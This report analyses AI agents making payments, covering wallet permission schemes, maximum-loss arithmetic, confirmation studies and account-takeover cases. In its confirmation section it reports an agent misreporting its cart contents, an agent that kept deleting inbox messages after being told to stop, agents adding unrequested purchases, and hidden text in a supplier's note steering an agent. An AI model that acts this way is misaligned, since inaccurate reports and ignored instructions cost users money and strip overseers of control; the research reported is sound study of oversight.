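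Ant's Agentic Mobile Protocol offers similar functions to other wallet companies. According to Alipay+, a user links an agent to the wallet once, sets how much it may spend and where, and confirms with a passkey, a login key stored on the user's device. Later payments are automatic. Each uses a one-time credential, so a thief who copied it could not use it again. This safeguard does not help if the agent itself makes a bad purchase.

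Google's AP2, short for Agent Payments Protocol, is an open standard that focuses on proof of what the user authorised. It uses mandates that the user signs cryptographically, which makes later changes detectable. If the user is present, the process is as follows:

1. The agent puts together a cart, and the merchant signs it as a promise to supply those goods at that price.
2. The user sees the cart on a trusted screen, one suitable for obtaining informed consent, and approves it by fingerprint or another check.
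3. The approval creates a signed Checkout Mandate that lists the goods. The merchant keeps it as evidence in case of a dispute.
4. A separate Payment Mandate may go to the card network and the bank, which approve or decline the payment.

If the user will be absent during the purchase, they have to sign before there is a cart. AP2's example is "buy these shoes for me when the price drops below $100". The agent repeats back what it thinks the user wants, and the user confirms. The Checkout Mandate then contains conditions instead of a final order, and it stays open until the agent finds a match. A merchant who is unsure whether the goods meet the conditions can require the user to come back and confirm.

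An open mandate would be useful evidence for distinguishing a payment outside the mandate from one the customer regrets. It also helps show consent when a customer disputes a payment covered only by a general permission, a problem that Payment Expert's *UPI agents could soon make payments on users' behalf* raises. But signing a vague condition doesn't make it clearer. Another of AP2's examples is two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000, and people could still disagree about what "close" means. A valid signature also doesn't rule out that someone manipulated the agent before it chose the goods.

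India's NPCI was preparing a national framework that would let AI agents make small UPI payments without approval for each one, Reuters reported in September 2026 (Deccan Chronicle, *India Preparing Framework to Let AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments*, 2026). The framework would build on Circle and Reserve Pay, groceries would be among the first uses, and banks might change Reserve Pay's limit and 90-day validity for agents (Apetrei, *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network*, 2026). Later uses could include investments at a price the user sets in advance.

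NPCI had scheduled the launch for 10 September but put it on hold the evening before. Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026) reports that the central bank had not yet cleared the protocol and that NPCI expected to spend a few months on user protection, liability and governance before seeking approval again. The article relies on unnamed sources, but five of them agreed on the delay.

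Agents can already pay through UPI despite the delay. In June the payment company Pine Labs launched P3P, which extends UPI's existing mandates to payments that an agent triggers. The user authorises once, and the agent chooses, negotiates and pays on its own. The first service to use P3P, Gullak, lets an agent buy digital gold at a target price, according to ANI's *Pine Labs Launches AI Agentic Payment Protocol for Frictionless UPI Transactions* (2026).

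The table compares all of these permissions. "Open" means that the published description does not settle the point.

| Permission | Amount | Time | Seller | Purpose | Later approval | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password-free payment | Cap on each payment | No fixed end | The linked shop or app | Anything it sells | None below the cap | User cancels in the wallet |
| UPI AutoPay | Set in the mandate | Recurring | One merchant | A bill, subscription or top-up | Usually none | User cancels the mandate |
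| UPI Circle for devices and software | ₹5,000 a payment, ₹15,000 a month | No fixed end | Any merchant in India | Anything | None within the limits | User unlinks the device |
| UPI Reserve Pay | ₹10,000 a block | 90 days | One merchant | Anything it sells | None | Block runs out, expires or is cancelled |
| WeChat AI card | The balance on the card | No fixed end | Sellers the agent can reach | Anything they sell | Password every time | User withdraws the money |
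| JD's ClawTip | Preset amount | Open | Agent chooses | Agent chooses | None within the amount | Open |
| Alipay's AI Wallet | Spending limits | Open | Open | Open | Depends on the service | User manages the agent's permission |
| Ant's Agentic Mobile Protocol | User sets | Open | User sets | User sets | None after the passkey | Open |
| AP2, user absent | Set in the mandate | Until the agent finds a match | Any that meets the conditions | The goods described | Merchant or bank can demand it | Purchase closes it; earlier withdrawal open |
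| Planned UPI agent framework | Small payments, limit open | Open | Merchants | User sets, groceries first | None for small payments | Open |

Of the terms a permission can set, the older permissions handle purpose worst. They specify the seller instead, since money reserved for a grocer will mostly buy groceries. The agent versions let users state a purpose directly, but then someone has to interpret it. The older UPI permissions are often clearer than the newer products about time limits and withdrawing permission.

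### The most a user can lose

The terms of a permission determine how much money a user can lose before noticing that something is wrong. The maximum is the smallest of three amounts:

loss ≤ min(B, n × c, p × k)

The first amount, B, is the available balance, including any money that arrives while the misuse continues. The second is the number of payments, n, times the cap on each, c. The third is the cap per period, p, times the number of periods in which the misuse occurs, k. If a permission lacks one of these caps, the amount based on it drops out of the calculation.

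Suppose a thief or a faulty agent misuses a permission for 60 days, from 15 January to 15 March 2027, and the user's bank account always has plenty of money. With Reserve Pay, only the blocked money can be spent, so the user can lose at most ₹10,000, whether they notice on the second day or the sixtieth.

Under Circle's limits for devices, the maximum loss is 3 × ₹15,000, or ₹45,000, because the 60 days fall in three calendar months. Nine payments of ₹5,000 would reach that maximum. If the misuse consisted of only four payments, the ₹5,000 limit per payment would keep the loss to ₹20,000. If the account never had more than ₹12,000 available in total, the loss could not exceed that amount.

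This assumes that the monthly limit resets on the first of the month, in which case the dates can matter more than the duration. The period from 31 January to 1 March 2027 lasts only 30 days but includes days in three months, so it also allows a loss of ₹45,000. A limit on any 30 consecutive days would reduce the maximum to ₹15,000 for that period and ₹30,000 for the full 60 days. The 24-hour rule would reduce the ₹45,000 to ₹35,000 if the user linked the device on 31 January, because the device could spend at most ₹5,000 that month.

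The block is much safer here, mainly because it does not refill. A user who reserves another ₹10,000 whenever the last block runs out, without checking the purchases, gives up most of that advantage. Blocks with several merchants also increase the total at risk. Some of that money may be borrowed, since Reserve Pay works with credit cards and credit lines as well as bank accounts.

The same reasoning applies to a prepaid balance like the one on WeChat's AI card. With 300 yuan on the card, the user can lose no more than 300 yuan even if the password check fails completely. An automatic top-up, like AutoPay's for toll tags, would remove that protection because B would then include whatever the top-ups added.

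These are maximum losses, and most mistakes would cost less. An agent that ordered ₹600 of unwanted groceries once a week would make nine purchases in 60 days and waste ₹5,400 under either permission. For a slow error like this, a monthly statement or an early expiry date probably helps more than a lower cap. Neither would have helped Chen, who lost almost 10,000 yuan in three minutes. Only a small balance, or a limit on total spending or on the number of payments, can contain a loss that fast.

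### Default enrolment and revocation

Limits on a permission are less reassuring if the user never meant to give it. Jia reports that a Qwen user, under the pseudonym Li Ming, agreed to AI payment while hurrying to get a cheap milk tea. Li later went through two or three levels of menus to switch it off. On Li's next order, Qwen switched AI payment back on by default when Li entered the payment password.

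This account comes from one anonymous user, but it is believable because it closely resembles the complaints about password-free payment, where people also gave a lasting permission while trying to get something cheap. If Li's experience was typical, Qwen's New Year promotion could have enrolled a great many people who mainly wanted a free drink.

Jia also writes that many users who switched off AI payment could no longer order and pay through the agent. Some loss of function is unavoidable, since an agent can't pay without permission, but the app could send the user to Alipay's ordinary checkout for that one order. Li's password paid for a drink and also restored a permission that Li had deliberately withdrawn. A user who agrees to the payment has not obviously agreed to restore the permission.

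Default enrolment may also be bad for business. Li Jiajia, a senior executive in Ant's payment division, has said that AI payment is slow to take off mainly because consumers are afraid to use it. Restoring a permission after a user has removed it could quickly increase enrolment, but it seems unlikely to reduce users' fear.

Switching off the older permissions was already tedious. CCTV's reporters had to go through seven screens in WeChat and six each in Alipay and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Cancelling one bicycle app's permission in Alipay took nine steps, including a question about the reason and a highlighted button to reconsider. The reporters tested the apps about two months before the pricing rules took effect, so their results can't show whether companies now comply with Article 20.

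They also found that users of some apps had to cancel the permission in the wallet because they couldn't do it in the app where they shopped. An agent adds another place to check. Someone who deletes a shopping agent might reasonably believe that its access has ended, when the wallet still holds the permission and a merchant still has a block on some of the user's money. A single list in the wallet, with an on/off button for each agent, would solve much of this problem, and is roughly what the Payment & Clearing Association has asked for with password-free payment. Each button would also have to stay off until the user turned it on.

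Two of the permissions in the table depend less on menus. A user of WeChat's AI card can move the money out, leaving the agent nothing to spend. A Reserve Pay block ends after 90 days even if the user has forgotten about it. Merchants can also release unused money or cancel the mandate earlier, according to Cashfree's *Reserve Pay*, but a user in a dispute with a merchant would be unwise to rely on that.

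### Whether tight limits make agents useless

An agent that can spend only a little, at one shop, for a few weeks may not seem worth having. People use an agent to save effort, and it saves less if they have to keep renewing its permission.

For routine shopping, the objection is weak. Seth (2026), in *When AI takes over the daily UPI payments*, imagines telling an agent to replenish the usual household items for under ₹2,000 a week, or to book a ride to the airport if the fare is below ₹600. Both tasks fit within Circle's existing limits. With Reserve Pay, a ₹10,000 block would cover five weeks of household items, so the user would enter a PIN about ten times a year. A ₹26,000 block would cover the full 90 days and require about four PIN entries a year. The larger block would save the user about six entries a year but raise the maximum possible loss by ₹16,000, which looks like a poor trade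 for most households.

The objection is stronger for expensive purchases. The $1,000 limit for concert tickets in AP2's example is nine or ten times the Reserve Pay limit. Flights, appliances and holidays may well exceed the Reserve Pay limit too, and comparing offers for them takes a person hours. Usually the agent could do the comparing and leave the user to approve one payment, as with partial delegation. Approval would take a few seconds, and the agent would still save the user hours of work. This fails when tickets sell out in minutes while the user is asleep or busy.

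The spending limit for those purchases has to be high, but the other terms can be tight. A mandate for two tickets to a named concert, from the official seller, on the day they go on sale, could safely have a much higher limit than a general permission to shop. The maximum loss would still be $1,000, but a thief would have little use for a permission that covers only those two tickets and expires the same night. Such a mandate takes longer to write than "get me some concert tickets", and users in a hurry may not bother.

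## Confirmation, warnings and delays

Most agent payments still require a person's approval. When Alipay opened AI Pay to outside agents such as Claude Code in April 2026, it required the user to confirm the order and authorise each payment, according to Fintech News Hong Kong's *Alipay Enables AI Agents to Make User-Approved Payments* (2026).

An approval step can prove that the account holder is present, show the user information about the payment, and give the user time to change their mind, though not every approval step does all three. A fingerprint check, for instance, proves who is there in about a second, but the user can pass it without reading anything and has no time to reconsider.

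### Proving who is present

Identity checks are probably the most successful part of confirmation. Indian officials report that account takeover fell after the Reserve Bank of India began requiring two proofs of identity. But the bank also restricted the storage of card numbers by shops and let cardholders switch off whole types of payment, so it is hard to say how much of the decline came from the second proof.

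Vietnam has required a face check for larger transfers since July 2024. This should stop some thieves, because a face is harder to steal than a password. It should do very little to prevent payments that people are tricked into making, since the victim will pass the check.

When an agent makes a payment, an identity check also proves that a person approved it. This is useful if a false web page has misled the agent, since the agent can't supply the user's face or password. Requiring the check only for larger payments keeps small purchases quick, but a thief or a faulty agent could then make many small payments, as in Chen's case. Requiring it once the day's total passes a threshold would be harder to get around.

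### Telling the user something useful

A payee-name check compares the name the user expects with the name on the receiving account. It might well have prevented the 1,618-yuan insurance payment. It would help much less against a fraudster who sells a non-existent laptop under their own name, or who has an excuse ready for the mismatch. India already has a name look-up, and most fraud there still consists of payments that people were tricked into making. There might be more fraud without the look-up, but nobody seems to have measured its effect. Users may get bored and stop checking, but an agent could compare the names every time, as long as it got the expected name from a reliable source.

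The evidence on scam warnings is better. *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023) reports an experiment in which 8,958 people in the UK completed three payment tasks in a mock banking app. The payments were for a new kitchen, a laptop on Facebook Marketplace and a tax demand, and one of the three was a scam with visible signs of fraud. Participants earned more if they made the genuine payments and avoided the scam. Each was randomly assigned to one of eight versions of the app.

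With the ordinary app, 22 per cent of participants paid the scammer. Messages about how much money they could lose reduced that share by about a fifth. Showing warnings mainly on risky payments had no clear effect on fraud by itself, though people completed more of the genuine payments. Prominent buttons to cancel, postpone or call the bank cut the rate to about 10 per cent, and combining them with the targeted warnings cut it to 4 per cent.

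The messages about losses also stopped having a significant effect when the scam was the third payment. The buttons with targeted warnings still cut fraud on that payment from 18 per cent to 1 per cent. An easy way to back out therefore seems to matter more than a frightening message, perhaps because people who already have doubts need a convenient way to act on them.

However, this also reduced the share of genuine payments that people completed, from 57 to 50 per cent. Both figures are low because the researchers had told participants that some requests might not be legitimate. For the same reason, Akesson and colleagues treat the fall as an upper bound.

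Scams are also far rarer in real life than in the experiment. UPI has one reported fraud in about 147,000 payments. If the best version of the app had the same proportional effects there, it would prevent about four frauds in five, but customers would abandon roughly 22,000 genuine payments for each fraud prevented. The real number would surely be much lower, since ordinary customers aren't expecting a trick, but a bank still can't sensibly treat every payment as suspicious.

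*Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025), a report for the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, also argues for fewer warnings, aimed at riskier payments, because people who see them constantly may dismiss them out of habit. It adds that a warning may work differently while someone is shopping than when they are paying. When an agent does the shopping, the user may not be present for it, so a warning on the final screen may be the only one they see.

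### Time to reconsider

A delay lets the user reconsider after a fraudster has hung up. In April 2026 the Reserve Bank of India proposed a one-hour wait before transfers of ₹10,000 or more. Transfers of that size account for nearly all the money in reported fraud. The payer's bank would provisionally debit the account, and the payer could cancel for any reason during the hour. If the payment looked unusual, the bank would explain why and ask the payer to confirm again. The central bank reasons that fraudsters depend on urgency and constant pressure, which the wait would interrupt.

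The proposal would let payers exempt an urgent payment or a trusted payee from the delay. The central bank acknowledges that this is a weakness, since a fraudster who can talk someone into a payment can probably talk them into an exemption too. The proposal also excludes merchant payments and recurring payments, so it wouldn't delay most of an agent's purchases.

Other countries use different triggers for delays. UK banks may hold a payment for up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Singapore's banks must impose at least 12 hours of restrictions after certain risky steps, such as activating digital banking on a new device or paying someone for the first time. Customers in China have been able to choose a delayed transfer since 2016. An optional delay is the least intrusive, but it probably helps only people who switch it on beforehand, because someone who believes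 a fraudster has no reason to choose it. Singapore's approach would suit agents well, because linking a new agent is much like activating a new device.

In November 2026 India's central bank published draft rules for two other safeguards, due to take effect in July 2027. One is a "stop switch" that immediately blocks further payments out of an account. The other lets customers name a trusted person, who must approve within one hour any transfer above a limit the customer chooses, according to Free Press Journal's *RBI Proposes 'Stop Switch' To Block Digital Banking Debits Instantly*. The April paper suggested making the trusted person mandatory for people with disabilities and those aged 70 and over, but the draft makes it voluntary. The delay was still under consideration on 1 December, according to Business Today's *A 'kill switch' for your bank account?* (2026).

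The stop switch exempts recurring payments. This makes sense for rent and loan instalments, but if a user presses it because an agent has gone wrong, the agent might still be able to spend under a recurring mandate.

There is little direct evidence that delays work. The UK experiment tested a button for postponing a payment, but only alongside buttons for cancelling and for calling the bank, so its separate effect is unknown. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that payments that people in the UK were tricked into making fell materially, and gives particular credit to the rule that banks must reimburse victims. That rule and the 72-hour hold both date from 2024, so it is difficult to tell from national totals how much the hold contributed. *Authorised Payment Fraud* (Jones, Kraft and Subramaniam, 2026), a guide for governments, does not rate individual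 measures because their success often depends on other conditions that vary greatly.

### The case for confirming every agent payment

It may seem safest to make the user approve everything an agent buys. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The user sees the relevant facts.
2. The user reads them.
3. The user can judge them.
4. The user can refuse in time.

If all four conditions hold, a wrong payment should go through only if the user wants it to. This conclusion depends on all four holding at once, and if each held 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, that would happen only 41 per cent of the time.

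Payments made under deception are the strongest counterexample. The victims of India's collect-request fraud all confirmed, but they misunderstood what they were approving. Fraudsters also adapt. Cavaglieri reports in *Watch out for the 'hybrid' payment scam that banks refuse to refund* that criminals in the UK are increasingly persuading victims to approve card payments, after banks improved their controls on transfers.

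Payments that users were deceived into confirming show that confirmation is not sufficient, but it could still catch many of an agent's ordinary errors, because nobody is on the phone pressing the user to accept them. Someone who asked for one bag of coffee and sees a bill for ten doesn't need to see through a lie to notice the mistake. Several recent studies of people supervising agents bear on how many such errors confirmation would catch.

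**Seeing the facts.** Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse actions by an agent, including purchases for a business. Half of the actions broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but hidden text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into the report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor, which sounds harmless.

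| What the approval screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the overall consequence in one statement | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

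Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The gap between the last two rows could be chance, since each group had only 20 people. So "Pay 18 yuan for a latte?" is a poor confirmation question if the user asked for a hot latte and the screen doesn't mention that this one is iced.

The facts on the screen also have to be true. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), participants used an agent to put a pizza in an online shopping cart. One participant also wanted garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed all three items and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. A payment screen should therefore take the order from the shop, not from the agent's account of what it did.

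Even an accurate confirmation screen usually leaves out the options the agent didn't choose. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 22 people either used manipulative websites themselves or watched recordings of an agent using them, with the option to stop it. When supervising, people avoided ten of the 16 kinds of manipulation more often than when working alone, two less often and four equally often. For example, 80 per cent avoided harmful default settings when supervising, compared with 33 per cent when working alone. But only a third avoided harm from information hidden on the page, and participants paid less attention to everything outside the agent's path. One said of the products the agent had passed over, "I did not even see other ones."

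The largest study of repeated approval prompts comes from programming. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with its coding agent and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

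Anthropic used these results to justify making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in human reviewers performing badly. The testers also had little to lose, since the project wasn't theirs. A person spending their own money would probably be more careful, and a price is easier to understand than a computer command. The decline within a session is harder to dismiss, because it matches how people treat other warnings.

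Some users stop reading confirmation prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) looked at 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session, and in 31 the prompt hadn't made the effect clear. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study with software workers, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A wallet that learned from a user's approvals could therefore infer preferences the user doesn't have.

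Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 3 per cent of its individual requests but 39 per cent of the plans it proposes. Users presumably reject some plans to get a better one. Even so, they seem to think more carefully when asked to approve a whole task than when asked to approve a long series of steps. A shopping agent might therefore ask the user to approve a weekly list instead of each item.

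In the same study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people used the agent to work out whether annual passes to an aquarium would save a family money. Ten of 12 attempts ended with the wrong answer. The researchers later tested a clearer display on 12 people, who found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. These studies are very small, but the last result suggests that better design alone may not fix confirmation. *Are You Sure?* (2026) says people check agents too little partly because fluent, confident agents invite trust.

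*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is the most relevant test of everyday purchases. In the study, 113 people who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60 per cent of these. About a third of them approved $12 of travel insurance that nobody had requested, and about a third approved a $25 airport lounge pass.

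Some participants may have liked the idea of insurance, particularly as the money wasn't real. If so, they changed their minds about what they wanted rather than missed an error. The shop makes a sale either way, so an agent that suggests extras when the user is approving a purchase could sell quite a lot of them.

A user can refuse a payment only if it is held until they respond. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but the agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox and didn't stop when told to. The instruction worked only if the agent followed it. If the wallet holds the money until the user enters a password, as WeChat's AI card does, the agent can't skip that step.

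A pause before payment gets people's attention, at least when it is unusual. Participants in the study by Tang and colleagues mostly accepted what the agent did while it browsed, but they almost always examined its actions when it explicitly asked, for instance before placing an order.

### An example with 100 payments

Suppose an agent makes 100 payments a month for one user, and two of them are wrong. The first is a 60-yuan coffee order from an unfamiliar seller that doesn't give refunds. The second is a 500-yuan order for the wrong size of shoes, from the user's regular shop at the regular price. Ten payments exceed 200 yuan, eight involve a change in seller, price or refund terms, and one correct payment is in both groups.

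The expected number of errors caught is the number of wrong payments the user is asked about, multiplied by the chance that the user notices each error. The table uses three values for this chance from the studies above: 5 per cent (Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts), 17 per cent (the same testers early on) and 60 per cent (Yan's participants).

| When the wallet asks | Prompts a month | Wrong payments shown | Caught at 5% | Caught at 17% | Caught at 60% |
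|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every payment | 100 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 1.20 |
| Above 200 yuan | 10 | 1 (shoes) | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| Seller, price or refund terms change | 8 | 1 (coffee) | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| Either of the two conditions above | 17 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 1.20 |

Confirming everything would catch twice as many errors as either single condition if users remained equally likely to notice them, but more prompts may make users less likely to notice. If users noticed 5 per cent of the errors shown to them with 100 prompts and 17 per cent with ten, asking only above 200 yuan would catch 0.17 errors a month, compared with 0.10 for asking every time. A rule that shows users half the errors catches more than asking every time only if it more than doubles their chance of noticing each one, which is impossible if they already notice 60 per cent when asked every time.

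Used alone, the two conditions catch the same number of errors, but at 60 per cent the amount rule would save an expected 300 yuan a month and the change rule 36 yuan. The change rule would be better for someone whose agent mostly makes small purchases from shops they don't know. Davidovic and Tourpe list tiered human approval among the safeguards now emerging for agent payments, and combining the two conditions is one simple version of it.

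In this example, the combination shows the user both errors with 17 prompts a month instead of 100. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each decision, so 100 prompts would take about 13 minutes a month and 17 would take just over two. The more informative screen that Hossain and colleagues tested took 33 seconds per decision, which would raise those times to 55 and nine minutes, so a detailed screen is much easier to justify if the user rarely sees it.

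People also refuse payments they should approve. Yan's participants blocked about 6 per cent of the actions the task required. At that rate, asking the user to confirm every payment would stop about six correct payments a month to catch 1.2 wrong ones, while the combined rule would stop about one correct payment. The user could usually repeat an order, but losing six good orders a month would be annoying.

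All of these rates come from other settings and could be far too high or too low here. More than a third of the agent's actions in Yan's study went beyond the request, compared with one payment in 50 here, and people probably check more carefully when errors are common. So 60 per cent is likely too high for a real user in an ordinary month. The 5 per cent is likely too low, since shoes are easier to check than code.

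It is also uncertain whether fewer prompts make people more careful. In another of Yan's groups, participants set rules in advance and then saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet they approved 67 per cent of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40 per cent in the group that confirmed everything. The comparison is imperfect because the rules determined which actions each person saw. People who set their own rules may have felt protected and relaxed, or they may have taken a prompt to mean the action was within the rules.

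The wallet can help by showing why a purchase needs confirmation. A reason such as "New seller, no refunds" gives the user something to check, which a bare password request doesn't. A button to postpone the purchase would probably help too, because such buttons worked well in the UK experiment, although nobody seems to have tested them on purchases by agents.

Neither condition would catch some errors. An iced latte ordered by mistake from the usual café at the usual price is neither expensive nor a change in the terms, so the wallet would request confirmation only if it did so for every purchase. By the thirtieth such request, the user would quite possibly approve the mistake anyway.

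## Account takeover

In an account takeover, a thief gains control of a user's account, or of an agent's access to it. A confirmation screen gives no protection if the thief is the one who confirms the payment. The payments that follow are unauthorised, even if the user helped the thief by mistake.

### How thieves get in

Payment apps usually ask for more than a password, so thieves look for a way past the second check. A thief who persuades a mobile carrier to move the victim's number to another SIM card receives any one-time code that the app sends by text. It is often easier to get the code from the victim, by phone or on a website that imitates the real one.

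Some thieves get into an account by pretending to have forgotten its password. Apps have to let honest customers recover their passwords, and they sometimes accept facts that a stranger could know, such as a date of birth. Other thieves use malicious software to read messages or record what the user types. Still others persuade the victim to install a genuine screen-sharing app, usually by calling and claiming to be from customer support, and then watch or operate the phone. This fraud is especially hard to detect because the payment comes from the victim's own phone.

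When the thief uses a different phone, the main defence is device binding, which ties an account to one phone so that a correct password on another isn't enough. Kumar, Kishore and colleagues (2020), in *Security Analysis of Unified Payments Interface and Payment Apps in India*, describe how it works on UPI:

1. The app sends details of the phone to the UPI server, which replies with a registration token, a 13-digit number.
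2. The app automatically sends the token back in a text message from that phone.
3. The server reads the sender's number from the text and ties that number to the phone.
4. The user picks a bank, and the server looks for an account registered under the number.
5. From then on, a payment needs both this phone and the user's PIN.

Device binding is weakest when a customer changes phones, because a thief with a stolen password would also be using a device that isn't linked to the account.

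A super-app puts several services behind a single login, so an account takeover can do more damage. GCash, a super-app in the Philippines, offers savings and loans as well as transfers, according to *GCash boosts security with new self service tools*, a notice from its parent company, Mynt. A thief who took over an account might therefore be able to move the savings and borrow in the victim's name.

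### Flaws in UPI's device binding

NPCI had not published the details of UPI's registration process, so Kumar and colleagues worked them out from seven payment apps, including Paytm, PhonePe and NPCI's own app, BHIM. They assumed that the user was careful and had an unmodified Android phone, but had installed a seemingly useful app that an attacker controlled.

If a phone failed to send the text message, the first version of UPI accepted weaker evidence that the phone belonged to the user's number. An attacker who could see the victim's incoming messages could use this fallback to bind a different phone to the victim's number. The server then revealed the victim's bank account details without requiring any secret shared with the bank. Setting a new payment PIN took a one-time code and details printed on the debit card, whereas a shop purchase with the same card required the card's PIN. In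 the worst case, these flaws together could have let an attacker empty the account of someone who had never used UPI.

The researchers first reported the problems in June 2017. UPI 2.0, released in August 2018, blocked the attacks in their original form, and NPCI removed the fallback from BHIM. When the study came out in 2020, the server still sent out account details too freely, and the details printed on a card were still enough to set a PIN. Kumar and colleagues left open whether an attacker could still make payments.

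The study shows that these methods were possible but reports no thefts that used them. India's central bank now calls account takeover negligible, so the remaining flaws have probably not led to large losses, although that doesn't prove anyone fixed them.

An app's own passcode added little protection, because an attacker could set up a new profile in the app and then exploit the layer that all the apps shared. A common protocol for agents could have the same problem, since a flaw in how it links agents to wallets would affect even a well-secured wallet. India's later rules for linking devices and software through UPI Circle are stricter.

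### Four thefts

Thieves found weaknesses in several different places in the cases below. Dollar amounts are approximate.

| Service | Date | Victims | Amount taken | Likely way in | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7pay, Japan | July 2019 | 808 customers | 38.6 million yen ($364,000) | Passwords reused from other sites | Promised repayment, reset shared logins, closed the service |
| Toss, South Korea | 3 June 2020 | 8 customers | 9.38 million won ($7,900) | Stolen personal details and a short password | Refunds the next day, stronger checks at three merchants |
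| GCash, Philippines | 8 May 2023 | More than 1,000 accounts | 37 million pesos ($660,000), an early estimate | Codes that users gave away | Restored balances, face check for all verified users |
| KT, South Korea | Up to September 2025 | 368 subscribers | 243 million won ($170,000) | Intercepted calls and texts | Full compensation, unused equipment blocked |

Thieves attacked 7pay, the payment app of 7-Eleven's Japanese stores, within days of its launch on 1 July 2019. The company first estimated 900 victims and losses of 55 million yen, but Mobile World Live gives a lower final count of victims. Early reports blamed a password-reset function that could send the reset message to a different email address (PYMNTS, *Hackers Make Off With $500K From 7-Eleven Japan App*). The parent company, Seven & i, later concluded that the thieves had probably tried passwords stolen from other websites.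 In a statement attached to Seven Bank's *Notice Concerning Discontinuation in Part of Business by Our Equity-Method Affiliates* (2019), it admitted that 7pay had too little protection against logins from several devices and that it hadn't given enough thought to a second proof of identity. The reset function could still have been a serious flaw, even if few thieves used it.

The company also made everyone with a 7iD, the login shared across the group's apps, choose a new password, so a theft from 808 people inconvenienced customers who may never have opened 7pay. Several companies in the group had helped build the system, and Seven & i questioned whether anyone had properly checked it as a whole.

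Toss is a Korean finance app with more than 40 services. About 30 businesses let its customers pay on a web page with only a name, phone number, date of birth and password, so thieves could spend from an account without the owner's phone. *Safety of fintech services questioned* (Kim, 2020) reports that four customers noticed payments they had not made, after which Toss found four more victims. Its fraud system had missed all eight. Toss then moved payment at the three merchants concerned into the app, which checks that the account's owner is paying. The thieves may never have controlled the victims' whole accounts, but they could still spend from them through the less secure web page.

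The Philippine privacy regulator traced the GCash theft to phishing, in which a false message or site tricks people into revealing credentials, and said the phishing had started on online gambling sites (National Privacy Commission, *NPC Concludes Investigation on Unauthorized GCash Transactions*, 2023). The governor of the central bank said that users had shared their one-time codes. GCash noticed many small transfers going to two bank accounts (Lucas, *GCash foils P37-M hack try; seized funds to be returned to users*, 2023). The banks froze both accounts quickly, and GCash recovered 80 per cent of the money (Fintech News Philippines, *Medalla Says GCash Hit by Phishing Scam*).

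The published figures for this case are hard to reconcile. Lucas puts the loss at a few thousand pesos per user, and Cueto, in *GCash fiasco due to phishing*, gives the number of accounts as "more than 1,000". But the early estimate of the total loss was 37 million pesos, which would be 37,000 per account across 1,000 accounts. Either many more accounts lost money or that estimate was too high.

KT's customers, by contrast, had done nothing wrong. KT is a mobile carrier whose subscribers can charge small purchases to their phone bills. Attackers copied the credentials of lost femtocells, small base stations that improve reception in homes, and used them to connect their own equipment to KT's network. When nearby phones connected to this equipment, the attackers could intercept the codes that approved payments. They made 777 payments, targeting sites that sell gift cards, according to Asia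 Economy's *KT Femtocell Hacking*. KT compensated the victims in full and began blocking 43,000 unused femtocells (Asia Economy's *KT*).

South Korea's privacy regulator, the PIPC (2026), found that the femtocells' credentials were valid for ten years and that KT let them connect from any internet address. The attackers had access for almost a year, and KT noticed only after customers complained about payments. The regulator fined KT 54 billion won, more than 200 times the amount stolen, for failing to protect personal data.

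The KT case is probably the closest parallel to the theft of an agent's credentials. The attackers copied a machine's credential, which kept working because nobody had cancelled it when the machine disappeared.

### The effect of a face check

GCash began requiring a face check for logins from new devices early in 2023, and had extended it to all fully verified users by 10 May, two days after the theft (Manila Bulletin's *GCash 'DoubleSafe' Face ID to block fraudsters* (2023)). With this check, a stolen PIN and one-time code are not enough to open the account on another phone. The check would probably have prevented much of the theft if every victim's account had already had it and the thieves were using their own phones.

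GCash said that by June it had blocked more than 750,000 takeover attempts and that scams had fallen by 60 to 70 per cent since it introduced the check, according to Malaya's *\`Double safe’ aids in blocking text scams*. A drop in scams is believable, but the figures are the company's own, and GCash doesn't say which scams it counted or over what period. Some fraudsters may also have switched to tricking victims into making the payment themselves.

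In the Philippines, social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information), account takeover and identity theft together caused 76 per cent of fraud losses in 2025, according to central bank data reported in Cigaral's *Human-focused scams lead PH fraud losses in 2025*. Hacking caused 13 per cent. The 76 per cent figure can't be compared with India's "negligible" because it doesn't separate account takeover from the other two.

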